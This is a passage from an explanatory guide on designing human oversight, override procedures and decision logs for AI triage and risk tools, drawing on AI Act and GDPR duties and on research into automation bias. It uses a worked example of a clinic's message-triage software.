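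Both laws let insurers approve claims automatically, so they require a person only where a mistake would deprive the patient of treatment. The clinic could apply the same principle by letting software raise a message's priority on its own but requiring a nurse to lower it. Neither law sets a minimum time for the review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals of more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

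### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that forbid fully automated decisions, protect human discretion or demand meaningful human input. He argues that people often can't do what these policies ask. The research he reviews finds that they defer to bad algorithmic advice, override good advice and struggle to tell one from the other. He also argues that requiring a safeguard that doesn't work makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame for its failures from the agency that bought it to front-line workers.

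If a law required the clinic's nurses to review every message within their current hours, they would have 90 seconds for each, half the time a careful reading takes. The clinic could then truthfully claim that a nurse had reviewed every message, and each nurse would be answerable for the messages she misread.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several roles for a human reviewer besides catching errors, including explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and being accountable for the result. A patient who contests a decision may need somebody to hear her out, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep human appeals, but it doesn't justify relying on a reviewer to catch misses. The paper also criticises laws that require a human without specifying the role or equipping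 anyone to fill it.

Another reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which an organisation can change. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, an adequate understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The AI Act addresses some of these conditions. It requires that overseers have authority, training and support, and it names automation bias. But being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and experiments are needed to test whether a better design does.

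Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. They would then submit that case to public review. Current law requires much less. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to describe their human oversight before first using most Annex III systems, but not to show that reviewers catch errors. The federal memorandum requires testing but not public approval. Green's objection applies most strongly to rules that an organisation can satisfy by having a person present. An organisation can answer much of it by testing its reviewers, whether or not the law requires it.

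### What would prove compliance

Written procedures are weak evidence of human oversight. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is no evidence of oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, their decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong. The table applies that standard to the main duties. Its last column suggests evidence that would persuade a sceptical auditor, which is often more than the law expressly requires.

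| Duty | Legal source and start date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let people override, reverse and stop the system | AI Act, Article 14; December 2027 for Annex III uses, August 2028 for regulated products | A dated drill in which a reviewer reversed a result and halted the system, with a record of what happened to the queue |
| Assign competent people with authority and support | AI Act, Article 26; same dates | Names, training records, written authority, and hours available compared with caseload |
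| Keep logs for at least six months | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26; same dates | The complete log of an old case that the auditor picked, retrieved on request |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk | AI Act, Articles 26 and 72; in practice the same dates | Measured error rates, the provider's monitoring plan, and the name of the person who can order suspension |
| Avoid solely automated significant decisions unless an exception applies | GDPR, Article 22; May 2018 | The legal exception relied on, or records of review time, changed outcomes and reasons |
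| Provide meaningful human involvement, or the safeguards that replace it | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025; February 2026 | What reviewers could see, cases where they departed from the advice, and the outcomes of challenges |
| Meet minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it | US memorandum M-25-21; April 2026 | Test results, impact assessment, appeal records, and any waiver |
| Have a clinician decide medical-necessity denials | California SB 1120, January 2025; Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 | The clinician's name and licence, the records opened, the time spent and individual reasons |

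## Designing an override that staff will use

Staff can have the right to override a system and hardly ever use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different access to training and other help. Clerks could refuse a result, but early statistics suggested they changed just under 1 in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They probably weren't convinced the rest were right, since 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that the profiling was useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch says clerks rarely changed results because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

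A high acceptance rate can mean that a tool is very accurate or that staff are unable to disagree with it. VioGén, a Spanish police tool, estimates the risk that a violent partner will attack again. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers accepted its risk level about 95% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether officers could realistically have disagreed.

Staff can realistically disagree with the software if they have the authority to change the outcome, time to judge the case and information that the software lacks. Disagreeing should also take no more effort than agreeing, and staff shouldn't be punished for a reasonable disagreement that turns out badly. Managers control most of this. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish caseworkers, notes that earlier research on oversight concentrated on the limits of human thinking. The study found that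 policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also affected how well caseworkers could supervise the system.

### Authority to change the outcome

An override works best when it takes effect immediately. If a nurse upgrades a message, it should move to the front of the queue without anyone else's approval. Nurses also need to be able to reopen cases that the software closed and correct errors in the record.

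Many organisations require a supervisor to approve overrides. This can stop a careless or prejudiced change, but it adds work only when staff disagree with the software, and it lets the supervisor see which staff keep disagreeing. It also delays the decision, which is most dangerous when staff want to raise a patient's priority, because an urgent patient waits while the supervisor decides.

Approval makes more sense for downgrades, where a mistake takes attention away from someone who needs it. At the clinic, 740 of the 800 flagged messages concern symptoms or medicines, and 394 of those are false alarms. If a second nurse took three minutes to check each downgrade, the clinic would need almost 20 more hours a month. The reading plan already takes 228 of its 250 hours, so these checks would use nearly all the spare time. It would take less time to let downgrades take effect immediately and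 have a second nurse check one in ten on the same day, but some wrong downgrades would get through.

### Equal effort for agreeing and disagreeing

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend action on immigration cases. In 2024 the Guardian reported, based on documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained, that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button and confirming that other records were up to date. The Home Office said that a person reviewed every recommendation. Both accounts can be true, but without the acceptance rates, outsiders can't tell how much the extra writing influenced officials' decisions.

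Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of extra work in an experiment. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

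Requiring workers to supply the right figure when they marked one as wrong changed which mistakes they made, but didn't make them less accurate overall. Workers who had to do this marked fewer figures as wrong, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who didn't, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors.

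That change matters in triage because overall accuracy weights a missed error and a needless correction equally. If the clinic made nurses fill in a form for every upgrade, it should expect fewer false alarms and more missed urgent messages. Paying for good work may not help. Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and the offer had no clear effect. The workers had no special expertise and no patients to worry about, so nurses might react less strongly to a few seconds of typing.

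Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people should decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another should correct it. At the clinic, a nurse could press "wrong queue" and leave a colleague to find the right one. The disadvantage is that the message might sit unread during the handover.

A clinic can also ask for override reasons without singling out disagreement. The table compares four rules for the 800 flagged messages. It assumes that a nurse confirms 360 and downgrades 440, and that a written reason takes 30 seconds and a choice from a short list takes five.

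| Rule | Extra time a month | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | None | Nobody knows why staff disagreed |
| Written reason for each downgrade | 3 hours 40 minutes | Agreeing is always quicker |
| Choice from a list for every decision | 1 hour 7 minutes | Staff may pick the first item, and the list won't cover surprises |
| Written reason for a random tenth of decisions | 40 minutes | Most disagreements go unexplained |

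A sensible default is for staff to choose a reason for the override from a list, with an optional box for comments. Written comments can reveal faults in the system that no list anticipates. If the law requires a written reason for a decision, the clinic should ask for one whether or not the nurse agreed with the software.

### Thirty seconds or three minutes

Reviewing the 800 flagged messages each month takes a nurse 6 hours and 40 minutes at 30 seconds per message, or 40 hours at three minutes per message. Managers who see only the number of messages reviewed could not tell the quick review from the slow one.

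Most people can read about 120 words in 30 seconds. That is enough for a short message and the software's label, but it leaves no time to open the patient's record. The nurse can correct a flag that the message itself shows to be wrong, such as one triggered by a request to update an "emergency contact". But she needs the record to assess a message like "A bit dizzy since Tuesday, should I keep taking both tablets?" In three minutes she could look at the medicines list, see that the patient started a second blood-pressure drug last week, check his latest kidney test and decide to ring him.

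Even a simple check can take longer than 30 seconds. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 48 seconds comparing one figure with one table, after some practice, and still misjudged about a third of the figures. Most noticed mistyped digits, but they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. More time wouldn't necessarily have taught them those rules, so a clinic also needs reviewers who know the work.

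A short review can still be useful if it covers more messages. With only 40 hours, the clinic could read 800 flagged messages for three minutes each or skim 4,800 messages for 30 seconds each. Reading the flagged messages carefully would remove false alarms but find none of the 40 urgent messages that the software missed. Skimming would cover all 4,500 messages about symptoms and medicines, which include 34 of those 40. Nurses would overlook some of them, but they don't need three minutes to recognise that a message like "my chest hurts" is urgent. A short-staffed clinic may therefore do better to skim all the messages about symptoms and medicines and keep the software's flags unless they are plainly wrong.

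The clinic should budget hours for the whole queue rather than set a time limit for each message. Some messages take ten seconds and others take ten minutes, and a nurse with a timer on her screen would be tempted to skip the difficult checks.

### Information the software lacks

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, distinguishes the recorded facts that software uses from the details that only a judge notices. Some of those details are informative, such as signs of remorse, but others are noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. A reviewer's extra knowledge can therefore make a decision better or worse.

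The override screen can help by showing which facts the software used and which were missing, then prompting the reviewer to add anything else she knows that matters. A colleague can assess "Patient's daughter says he is confused" much more easily than "seems unwell", because the daughter's report can be checked. These additions mean more reading on every case, and a long list of inputs would make an important missing fact harder to spot.

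If a system gives staff no way to record what they know about a case, they may work around it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, interviewed staff who carried out the Polish profiling. The questionnaire had no answer option for homelessness. One counsellor said that when the real obstacle was the lack of a registered address, she chose "too much competition" as the reason the person couldn't find work. Staff also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the group furthest from the labour market, whatever score the computer produced.

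The Polish override rate therefore missed some of the discretion that clerks used. A clerk who steers the answers until the computer gives the result she wants will appear to agree with the computer. The records will also contain false answers, which could mislead anyone who later studies or retrains the system. The interviews don't show how common this was, but they are a good reason to let staff record that the form doesn't fit a person.

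### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees the software's score first may never form her own opinion. Some organisations therefore ask staff to record a provisional decision before they see the score.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly advice can affect people who would otherwise choose evenly. The researchers gave 528 participants four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Names and club memberships indicated each candidate's race, and the researchers had tested the work histories to make sure they were similar in quality. Participants made 1,526 selections for 16 jobs. The jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

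Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or even-handed advice. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, in up to 90% of cases. Under some conditions, even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant followed it. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

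These participants had little reason to override any single recommendation, because the candidates were about equally good and the bias was visible only across many selections. Asking participants for a provisional choice first might have kept their choices even-handed, but Wilson and colleagues didn't test that. An employer would still need to compare outcomes between groups, because reviewers who see one vacancy at a time can't detect this kind of bias.

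Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers chose the right category for 82% of the X-rays when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

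Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested provisional decisions in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a small study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often whether it was right or wrong, so judging first didn't make them better at recognising its mistakes. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found it less useful. The extra step didn't make them slower.

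It therefore works best for cases that staff already handle well without help, which the clinic can identify from its months of shadow mode. It is a poor choice where nurses often miss something that the software catches. The clinic could also use it on a random share of messages to keep measuring what nurses would decide alone.

A ranked queue makes it difficult to hide the score. If the software puts the most urgent messages at the top, the nurse can guess a message's score from its position. Shuffling the queue would solve this, but some urgent patients would then wait longer. Where nurses read every message the same day, the clinic could shuffle messages within small batches, which would delay urgent ones by only a few minutes. Otherwise it should keep the ranking and accept that the nurse's provisional decision isn't fully independent of the score.

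### Blame for disagreeing

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a setting where a recommendation was added years after people had started using risk predictions, while the prediction itself stayed the same. In Kentucky, a court officer describes each new defendant to a judge over the phone, and the judge decides within minutes whether to require money for release. A checklist already rated the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

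The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose from 31% by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases. Some of that rise may be due to the law also requiring judges to consider the risk rating, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Judges had rarely been lenient in such cases, so this is an increase of only about five or six percentage points.

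She also looked at defendants with minor charges and no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a rating to see that they were low-risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. This suggests that the recommendation did more than give judges new information.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge, but a judge who followed the state's recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because court records don't show whether judges feared blame. Judges may also have felt that they should respect a policy that elected lawmakers had chosen, and a hospital's triage software wouldn't have that kind of authority.

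Judges could override the recommendation simply by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". If lenient decisions rose from 31% to about 46%, judges still rejected the recommendation in roughly half the cases it covered. This helps to reconcile Albright's result with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that judges often override risk tools, which have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A recommendation can change many decisions even when people often reject it, so a high override rate doesn't show that a system has little influence.

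McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give a mathematical account of how blame distorts a decision. They treat the recommendation as a default and assume that a mistake costs the decision-maker more if she made it against the advice. In the clinic, let *F* be the cost of treating a non-urgent message as urgent and *M* the cost of leaving an urgent one in the routine queue. A nurse who wants to minimise the expected cost should leave a message in the routine queue only if its chance of being urgent is no higher than

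*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *F* is 1 and *M* is 19, that limit is 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose the software recommends the routine queue, and a nurse who raises a false alarm against that advice has to defend herself to a manager. Call this extra cost *d*. Her limit becomes

(*F* + *d*) / (*F* + *M* + *d*)

If *d* is 1, the limit rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. The nurse will now leave a message in the routine queue if it has a 7% chance of being urgent, although she believes patients would be better off if she upgraded it. Out of 1,000 such messages, about 70 would be urgent.

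Blame can also make staff too cautious. If the software recommends urgent treatment and the nurse faces an extra penalty of 20 for a miss after overriding it, her limit for downgrading falls from 5% to 1/40, or 2.5%. She will leave more false alarms in the urgent queue, where they delay other patients. In both cases her private knowledge has less effect on the decision, which defeats much of the purpose of asking her.

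Managers can reduce *d*. When something goes wrong, they should ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the nurse knew at the time, and they should examine mistakes just as closely when the nurse agreed with the software. UMass Memorial's promise to its nurses' union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding KATE is a good start, but an employer's promise can't protect a nurse from a court or a professional regulator. Managers must also remain free to act when someone repeatedly makes careless overrides. They should look for a pattern over many cases and start with training.

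If managers can't reduce the blame, McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain assumptions, designers should issue fewer of the recommendations that are risky for staff to reject. A clinic whose nurses never dare to downgrade a flag could therefore raise the cut-off for flagging. This result comes from a model, so the clinic would have to check that the higher cut-off didn't simply cause more missed cases.

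### When staff ignore correct alerts

Staff can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the software when it is right. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues studied this risk in Copenhagen in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (2021). Their software monitored emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert for only a randomly selected share of those calls.

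Doctors later confirmed 654 cardiac arrests among these calls. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%), and those who didn't see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). This difference could be due to chance. Dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of these arrests, so the software had limited room to help, but dispatchers who received a correct alert still missed 22 arrests (6.9%).

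The trial doesn't establish why. Only about one alert in eight was for a confirmed cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt an alert. They were also talking to frightened callers, and accepting an alert they disagreed with would have meant telling the caller to start chest compressions.

Making alerts harder to dismiss, for instance by requiring a reason, would mostly add work for dispatchers who were right, since there were seven false alerts for every correct one. A better alert would prompt a quick check, such as "Ask again whether the patient is breathing normally." The dispatcher wouldn't have to decide whether to trust the software, and the answer would give her new evidence. Dispatchers in the trial saw about half of the 4,588 false alerts, or roughly 2,300. Even if asking again had led them to recognise all 22 missed arrests, they would have asked needlessly about 100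 times for each extra arrest recognised. At five seconds a question, that is just under nine minutes of dispatchers' time per extra arrest, which seems reasonable, but only a new trial could show how many more arrests they would recognise.

### The clinic's override rules

The clinic can decide which of these measures its staff have time for, on top of the 228 hours they need to read 4,560 messages. The estimates below are guesses that the clinic should replace with measured times after the first month.

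| Measure | Extra hours a month |
|---|---|
| Nurses make a provisional decision on all 2,000 symptom messages before they see the flag (15 seconds each) | 8.3 |
| Staff choose a reason from a list for every decision, whether they agree or disagree (5 seconds each) | 6.3 |
| A second nurse checks one in ten downgrades of flagged symptom and medicine messages (3 minutes each) | 2.0 |

Upgrades take effect at once and need no approval. The symptom queue stays in the software's order, so that the most urgent patients don't wait just to make provisional decisions more independent. The total is about 245 hours, which leaves five hours for busy weeks and sick leave. One nurse's absence for a day would use that up, so the clinic should decide in advance what to drop when it is short of staff. It should drop the provisional decisions first, because they take the most time and have the weakest evidence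 behind them.

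## What to record at each decision

An override log records what the system proposed, what the person decided, and when and why. It must include the cases where the person agreed with the system. Most of this takes no staff time, because the software can save its own score and record when someone opens a message. At the clinic, staff enter only their decisions and reasons, and the 245 hours already include that work.

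### Fields and the questions they answer

A field belongs in the log only if somebody will need it later. The AI Act leaves much of this list to the clinic.

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Case number, type and time of arrival | Which kinds of case go wrong? |
| Inputs as they stood when the software scored the case | Did the software misjudge good information, or was its information wrong? |
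| Versions of the model, rules and prompt | Did the errors start when somebody changed the system? |
| Score | Was this a near miss or a confident mistake? |
| Cut-off in force | Would another cut-off have changed the result? |
| What the system proposed or did | Did the person disagree with it? |
| Queue position and number of cases waiting | Did the ranking decide who waited? |
| Who opened the case and when, or that nobody did | Did anyone have a chance to catch an error? |
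| First judgement, before seeing the flag | What would staff decide without the software? |
| Final decision | How often do staff change the result, and in which direction? |
| Reason | What did the person know that the software didn't? |
| Time from opening to decision | Could the person have checked the patient's record? |
| Later outcome | Who turned out to be right? |

The log needs a copy of the inputs because the records they came from keep changing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that call screeners in Allegheny County had seen with scores recalculated later, and some didn't match. One cause was that live database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts about a family. Another was that the records had since been updated, for instance to name a different person as the perpetrator. Someone with only the current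 records couldn't tell a software fault from an ordinary update.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out a detailed format for such logs. To protect privacy, it recommends storing personal data as a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. A hash can show that a patient's medicines list has changed, but it can't be used to recover the old list. The clinic should therefore keep a dated copy of the inputs in its patient record system and put only the hash in the log. Solozobov assessed the format on paper, using published speeds of existing logging systems, so its performance in a working triage service is still unproven.

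The "final decision" field needs more options than agree and disagree. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which uses air traffic control as an example, also lists modifying the recommendation, asking someone else to verify it and escalating the problem. If the clinic's screen has no button for "asked a colleague", an unsure nurse has to record that she agreed or disagreed, and the log won't show that she was unsure.

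The number of cases waiting shows how much time the reviewer had. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log of actions alone can't show whether a person had the authority and time to intervene. An agreement after 20 seconds is more likely to reflect time pressure when 200 cases are waiting than when five are.

### Agreements and unopened cases

Solozobov requires every record to state whether a person overrode the system. This is better than logging only overrides, but a "no" can mean either that a nurse agreed or that nobody opened the message, so the clinic needs to record these two cases separately.

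Suppose the clinic's nurses and pharmacists make no mistakes for a month. They downgrade 440 flagged messages and upgrade 34 unflagged ones, for a total of 474 overrides. That is 4.7% of all 10,000 messages, or 10.4% of the 4,560 they read. They change 55% of the flagged messages but only 0.9% of the 3,760 unflagged messages they read. The clinic can't calculate any of these rates from the 474 overrides alone. If staff fell behind and read only half as many unflagged messages, they might make 17 upgrades instead of 34. In a log of overrides, the software would then appear to have improved.

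The 3,990 appointment messages the software closes each month need entries too, or the clinic will have no list from which to draw a random audit sample. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, treats logging only a sample of events as a fault.

Hospitals often record too little about the alerts that doctors accept. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, 2022) studied two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. The hospitals' reports gave no details of the accepted alerts, so the researchers couldn't examine the characteristics of useful ones.

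### Changed cut-offs and prompts

If the clinic lowers its cut-off to catch more urgent messages, the software might flag 1,100 a month instead of 800. Of those 1,100, 376 would be urgent and 724 would not, so nurses who judge as well as before would downgrade 66% of flags instead of 55%. If the log records "model 3.2" for both months but not the cut-off, a manager could easily conclude that the model had got worse or that the nurses had stopped trusting it.

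A small change to a rule can have a large effect. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, describe a hospital alert for patients who take a certain type of antidepressant and are due to have an anaesthetic. Someone preparing a guide to the alert made it appear for every adult so that it would be easier to screenshot, and the change accidentally reached the live system. The alert appeared for 2,042 patient encounters in four hours, compared with an average of 1.5 a day after the repair.

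In a triage tool built on a language model, the prompt (the written instructions the model receives with each case) can work like such a rule. One new sentence about dizziness could move many messages up the queue even though the model stays the same. A supplier that hosts the model may also replace it without telling the clinic. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) therefore includes a checklist item on whether the logs identify outside AI components and their versions. The clinic should give every change to a model, cut-off, rule or prompt its own version number and start time, and keep the old text and settings, since a number alone doesn't show what changed.

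### Reason codes and free text

Counts of reason codes may mean very little. Doctors in the Saudi hospitals chose "physician approved override" for 43% of their 4.2 million overrides, which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. For another 38% they chose "no overridden reason selected". They entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and about two-thirds of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Yet two pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides judged 244 appropriate, so staff who give poor reasons may still be making good decisions.

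Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the option to give no reason. Doctors would probably choose another uninformative code in many of those cases, and the hospitals would lose a record of when doctors didn't want to explain themselves.

A list of override reasons can also hide disagreement if it has no option for reporting a wrong recommendation. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert that doctors could override by choosing to repeat the measurement, order a different dose, review the chart, talk to the patient, or "other". The list had no code for a wrong recommendation, although disagreement was a common theme in the doctors' written comments. Including "other" doesn't solve this, because people seldom explain why they chose it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts, clinicians chose "other" for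 98 overrides but wrote an explanation for only 18.

The clinic's override codes should describe what was wrong or missing, such as "record out of date" or "patient told us more". Some staff will still pick the first code on the list. To find out how many, the clinic could give each nurse the list in a different fixed order. If most nurses favour the code at the top of their own list, the counts reflect list order more than the nurses' reasons.

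Free text is worth the extra time when a comment exposes a fault that no code covers. Rubins and colleagues describe an alert warning that a patient about to have heart surgery hadn't received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. A user overrode it, commenting that the patient had already received one. The hospital's team found that carvedilol, a common beta blocker, was missing from the alert's list of drugs. Adding it cut the number of alerts by 97%. Aaron, McEvoy and Ray found in *Cranky comments* (2019) that strongly negative comments often accompany broken rules, so even bad-tempered comments can help.

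Somebody has to read the comments. This took about an hour per working day at Mass General Brigham, one of the two hospital systems in Rubins and colleagues' study, where users commented on 1.8% of alerts. At that rate the clinic would receive about 80 comments a month, which one person could read in an hour or two. A label next to the comment box should state who reads the comments and when, because some hospital users typed their passwords into the box and others left instructions such as "please discuss with patient" for colleagues who never saw them.

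### What damages the record

The log misses any override that staff make outside the system. A nurse who is worried about a message may ring the patient but leave the message in the routine queue, and the log will record that she agreed with the software. The clinic can catch some of these cases by checking the log against its phone records for same-day calls about routine messages.

Staff can change the inputs instead of the result, as the Polish job counsellors did. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that caseworkers and foster parents manipulated an assessment of children's needs that also affected foster parents' pay. Because of the exaggerated scores, some children went to therapy they didn't necessarily need.

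If a nurse selects 50 messages and approves them together, the log records 50 agreements even if she read none of them. Bulk approval may be reasonable for 50 copies of the same form, but the log should mark them as a batch and the clinic should leave them out of its agreement rate.

A reason written the next day may reflect what has since happened to the patient more than what the nurse knew at the time. The log should therefore record when each reason was written and accept corrections only as additions, so that the original stays visible. This also guards against deliberate editing. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. One respondent reported seeing people change information in bulk to meet performance targets and change it back after the audit. In Solozobov's format, each record contains a hash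 of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain of hashes, though this check can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

### Staff who fear the log

Nearly a quarter of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. Employees can have good reason to. NaviHealth, which manages care for UnitedHealth's patients after they leave hospital, used an algorithm to predict how long each patient would stay in a nursing home. According to STAT's *Denied by AI*, NaviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who didn't keep to the predictions risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth had described the algorithm as merely a guide. If staff agreed with the algorithm under such a target, their agreement would not be evidence that it was right.

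Being watched can also make people override too much. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with AI advice, and an evaluator's ratings decided who would be invited back at double the pay. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator saw only their accuracy. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, that rate fell to 26.2% and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation in which workers override the software to look skilled, because it is hard to justify employing someone who never does.

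The workers in Almog's study knew that the evaluator had been told to judge them only on expected accuracy, but they still relied on the AI less. So a manager's promise to ignore override figures may not be enough. The clinic should keep individual figures away from anyone who decides on pay or contracts.

### Named data and retention

Analysing decisions by person can reveal large differences that an average would hide. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior child abuse call screeners were far more likely than newer ones to send a report for investigation, even when the risk score and other details were the same. Newer screeners followed the score more closely. At the clinic, this analysis might show that one nurse confirms everything within five seconds and needs training or a lighter workload.

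The case against individual figures is that they are easy to misread. If five nurses shared the reading equally, each would make about seven upgrades a month, and chance alone could put the number anywhere from 2 to 12. A nurse who covers Monday mornings may also see sicker patients than her colleagues. The records can also be wrong. Warehouse workers in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) described scanners that logged them out without warning, and errors in their recorded time could lead to a penalty.

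The clinic can get most of the benefit by comparing groups, such as new and experienced staff. It should use individual figures only for training, and only after several months. The log should identify staff by code, and one clinical lead who doesn't set pay should hold the list of names. In a team of five, colleagues could match codes to names from the shift times, so few people should have access even to the coded log. The lead should look up a name only for training or to investigate a complaint or serious error, and the system should record each lookup.

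Staff should know these rules before logging starts. Some managers in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) kept monitoring secret to avoid making workers anxious, but the secrecy made workers anxious and more suspicious of their employers.

Each entry also contains a patient's health data, so the clinic shouldn't keep it forever. It could keep full entries while the patient can still complain or sue, then delete the message text, comments and staff codes. The versions, scores, decisions and outcomes would remain for statistics.

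### A complete entry

This invented entry records a message that the software ranked low and a nurse upgraded.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Message 48213, medicines, received Thursday 12 November 2026, 08:52 |
| Inputs | "A bit dizzy since Tuesday, should I keep taking both tablets?" Patient aged 71. Medicines list copied on 1 November, showing one blood-pressure drug |
| Versions | Model 3.2, rules 14, prompt 9 |
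| Score and cut-off | 0.08; messages at 0.15 or above get a flag |
| System's proposal | No flag; send to pharmacist |
| Queue | Position 83 of 117 waiting |
| Opened | 11:36 by N-04 |
| First judgement | None (the clinic asks for one only on symptom messages) |
| Final decision | 11:40, upgrade to urgent and ring the patient |
| Reason | Code: record out of date. Comment: "Second blood-pressure tablet started 5 Nov" |
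| Time spent | 4 minutes |
| Outcome, added 13 November | Blood pressure low; doctor stopped the second tablet on 12 November |

The clinic can use this entry to answer several questions:

- How long did the message wait before anyone read it? It waited 2 hours and 44 minutes.
- Did the software have the facts it needed? No, because its copy of the medicines list was older than the second prescription.
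- Would a lower cut-off have flagged the message? Yes, at 0.08 or below.
- Would the software have flagged it with an up-to-date list? The clinic can find out by running the same versions again, if the supplier has kept them.

Other questions need more evidence than one entry can provide:

- How often does the software miss messages like this one?
- How many extra false alarms would a cut-off of 0.08 cause?
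- Would the patient have come to harm if the message had stayed in the routine queue?
- Would the nurse have made the same decision without seeing the software's proposal, and would a colleague have agreed with her?

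## Finding faults in the system from override patterns

One override shows that a nurse disagreed with the software about one message. Sorting several hundred overrides by case type, site, reviewer, score and system version can help show why nurses disagree with it. The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. For example, retraining the model won't help if the medicines list arrives late, and changing the cut-off won't help if a nurse misreads the protocol.

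### Five causes and their patterns

| Cause | Typical pattern | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Reviewers at every site reject the same type of case, even when its score is far from the cut-off. The overrides often begin with a new version | Run old cases through the previous version |
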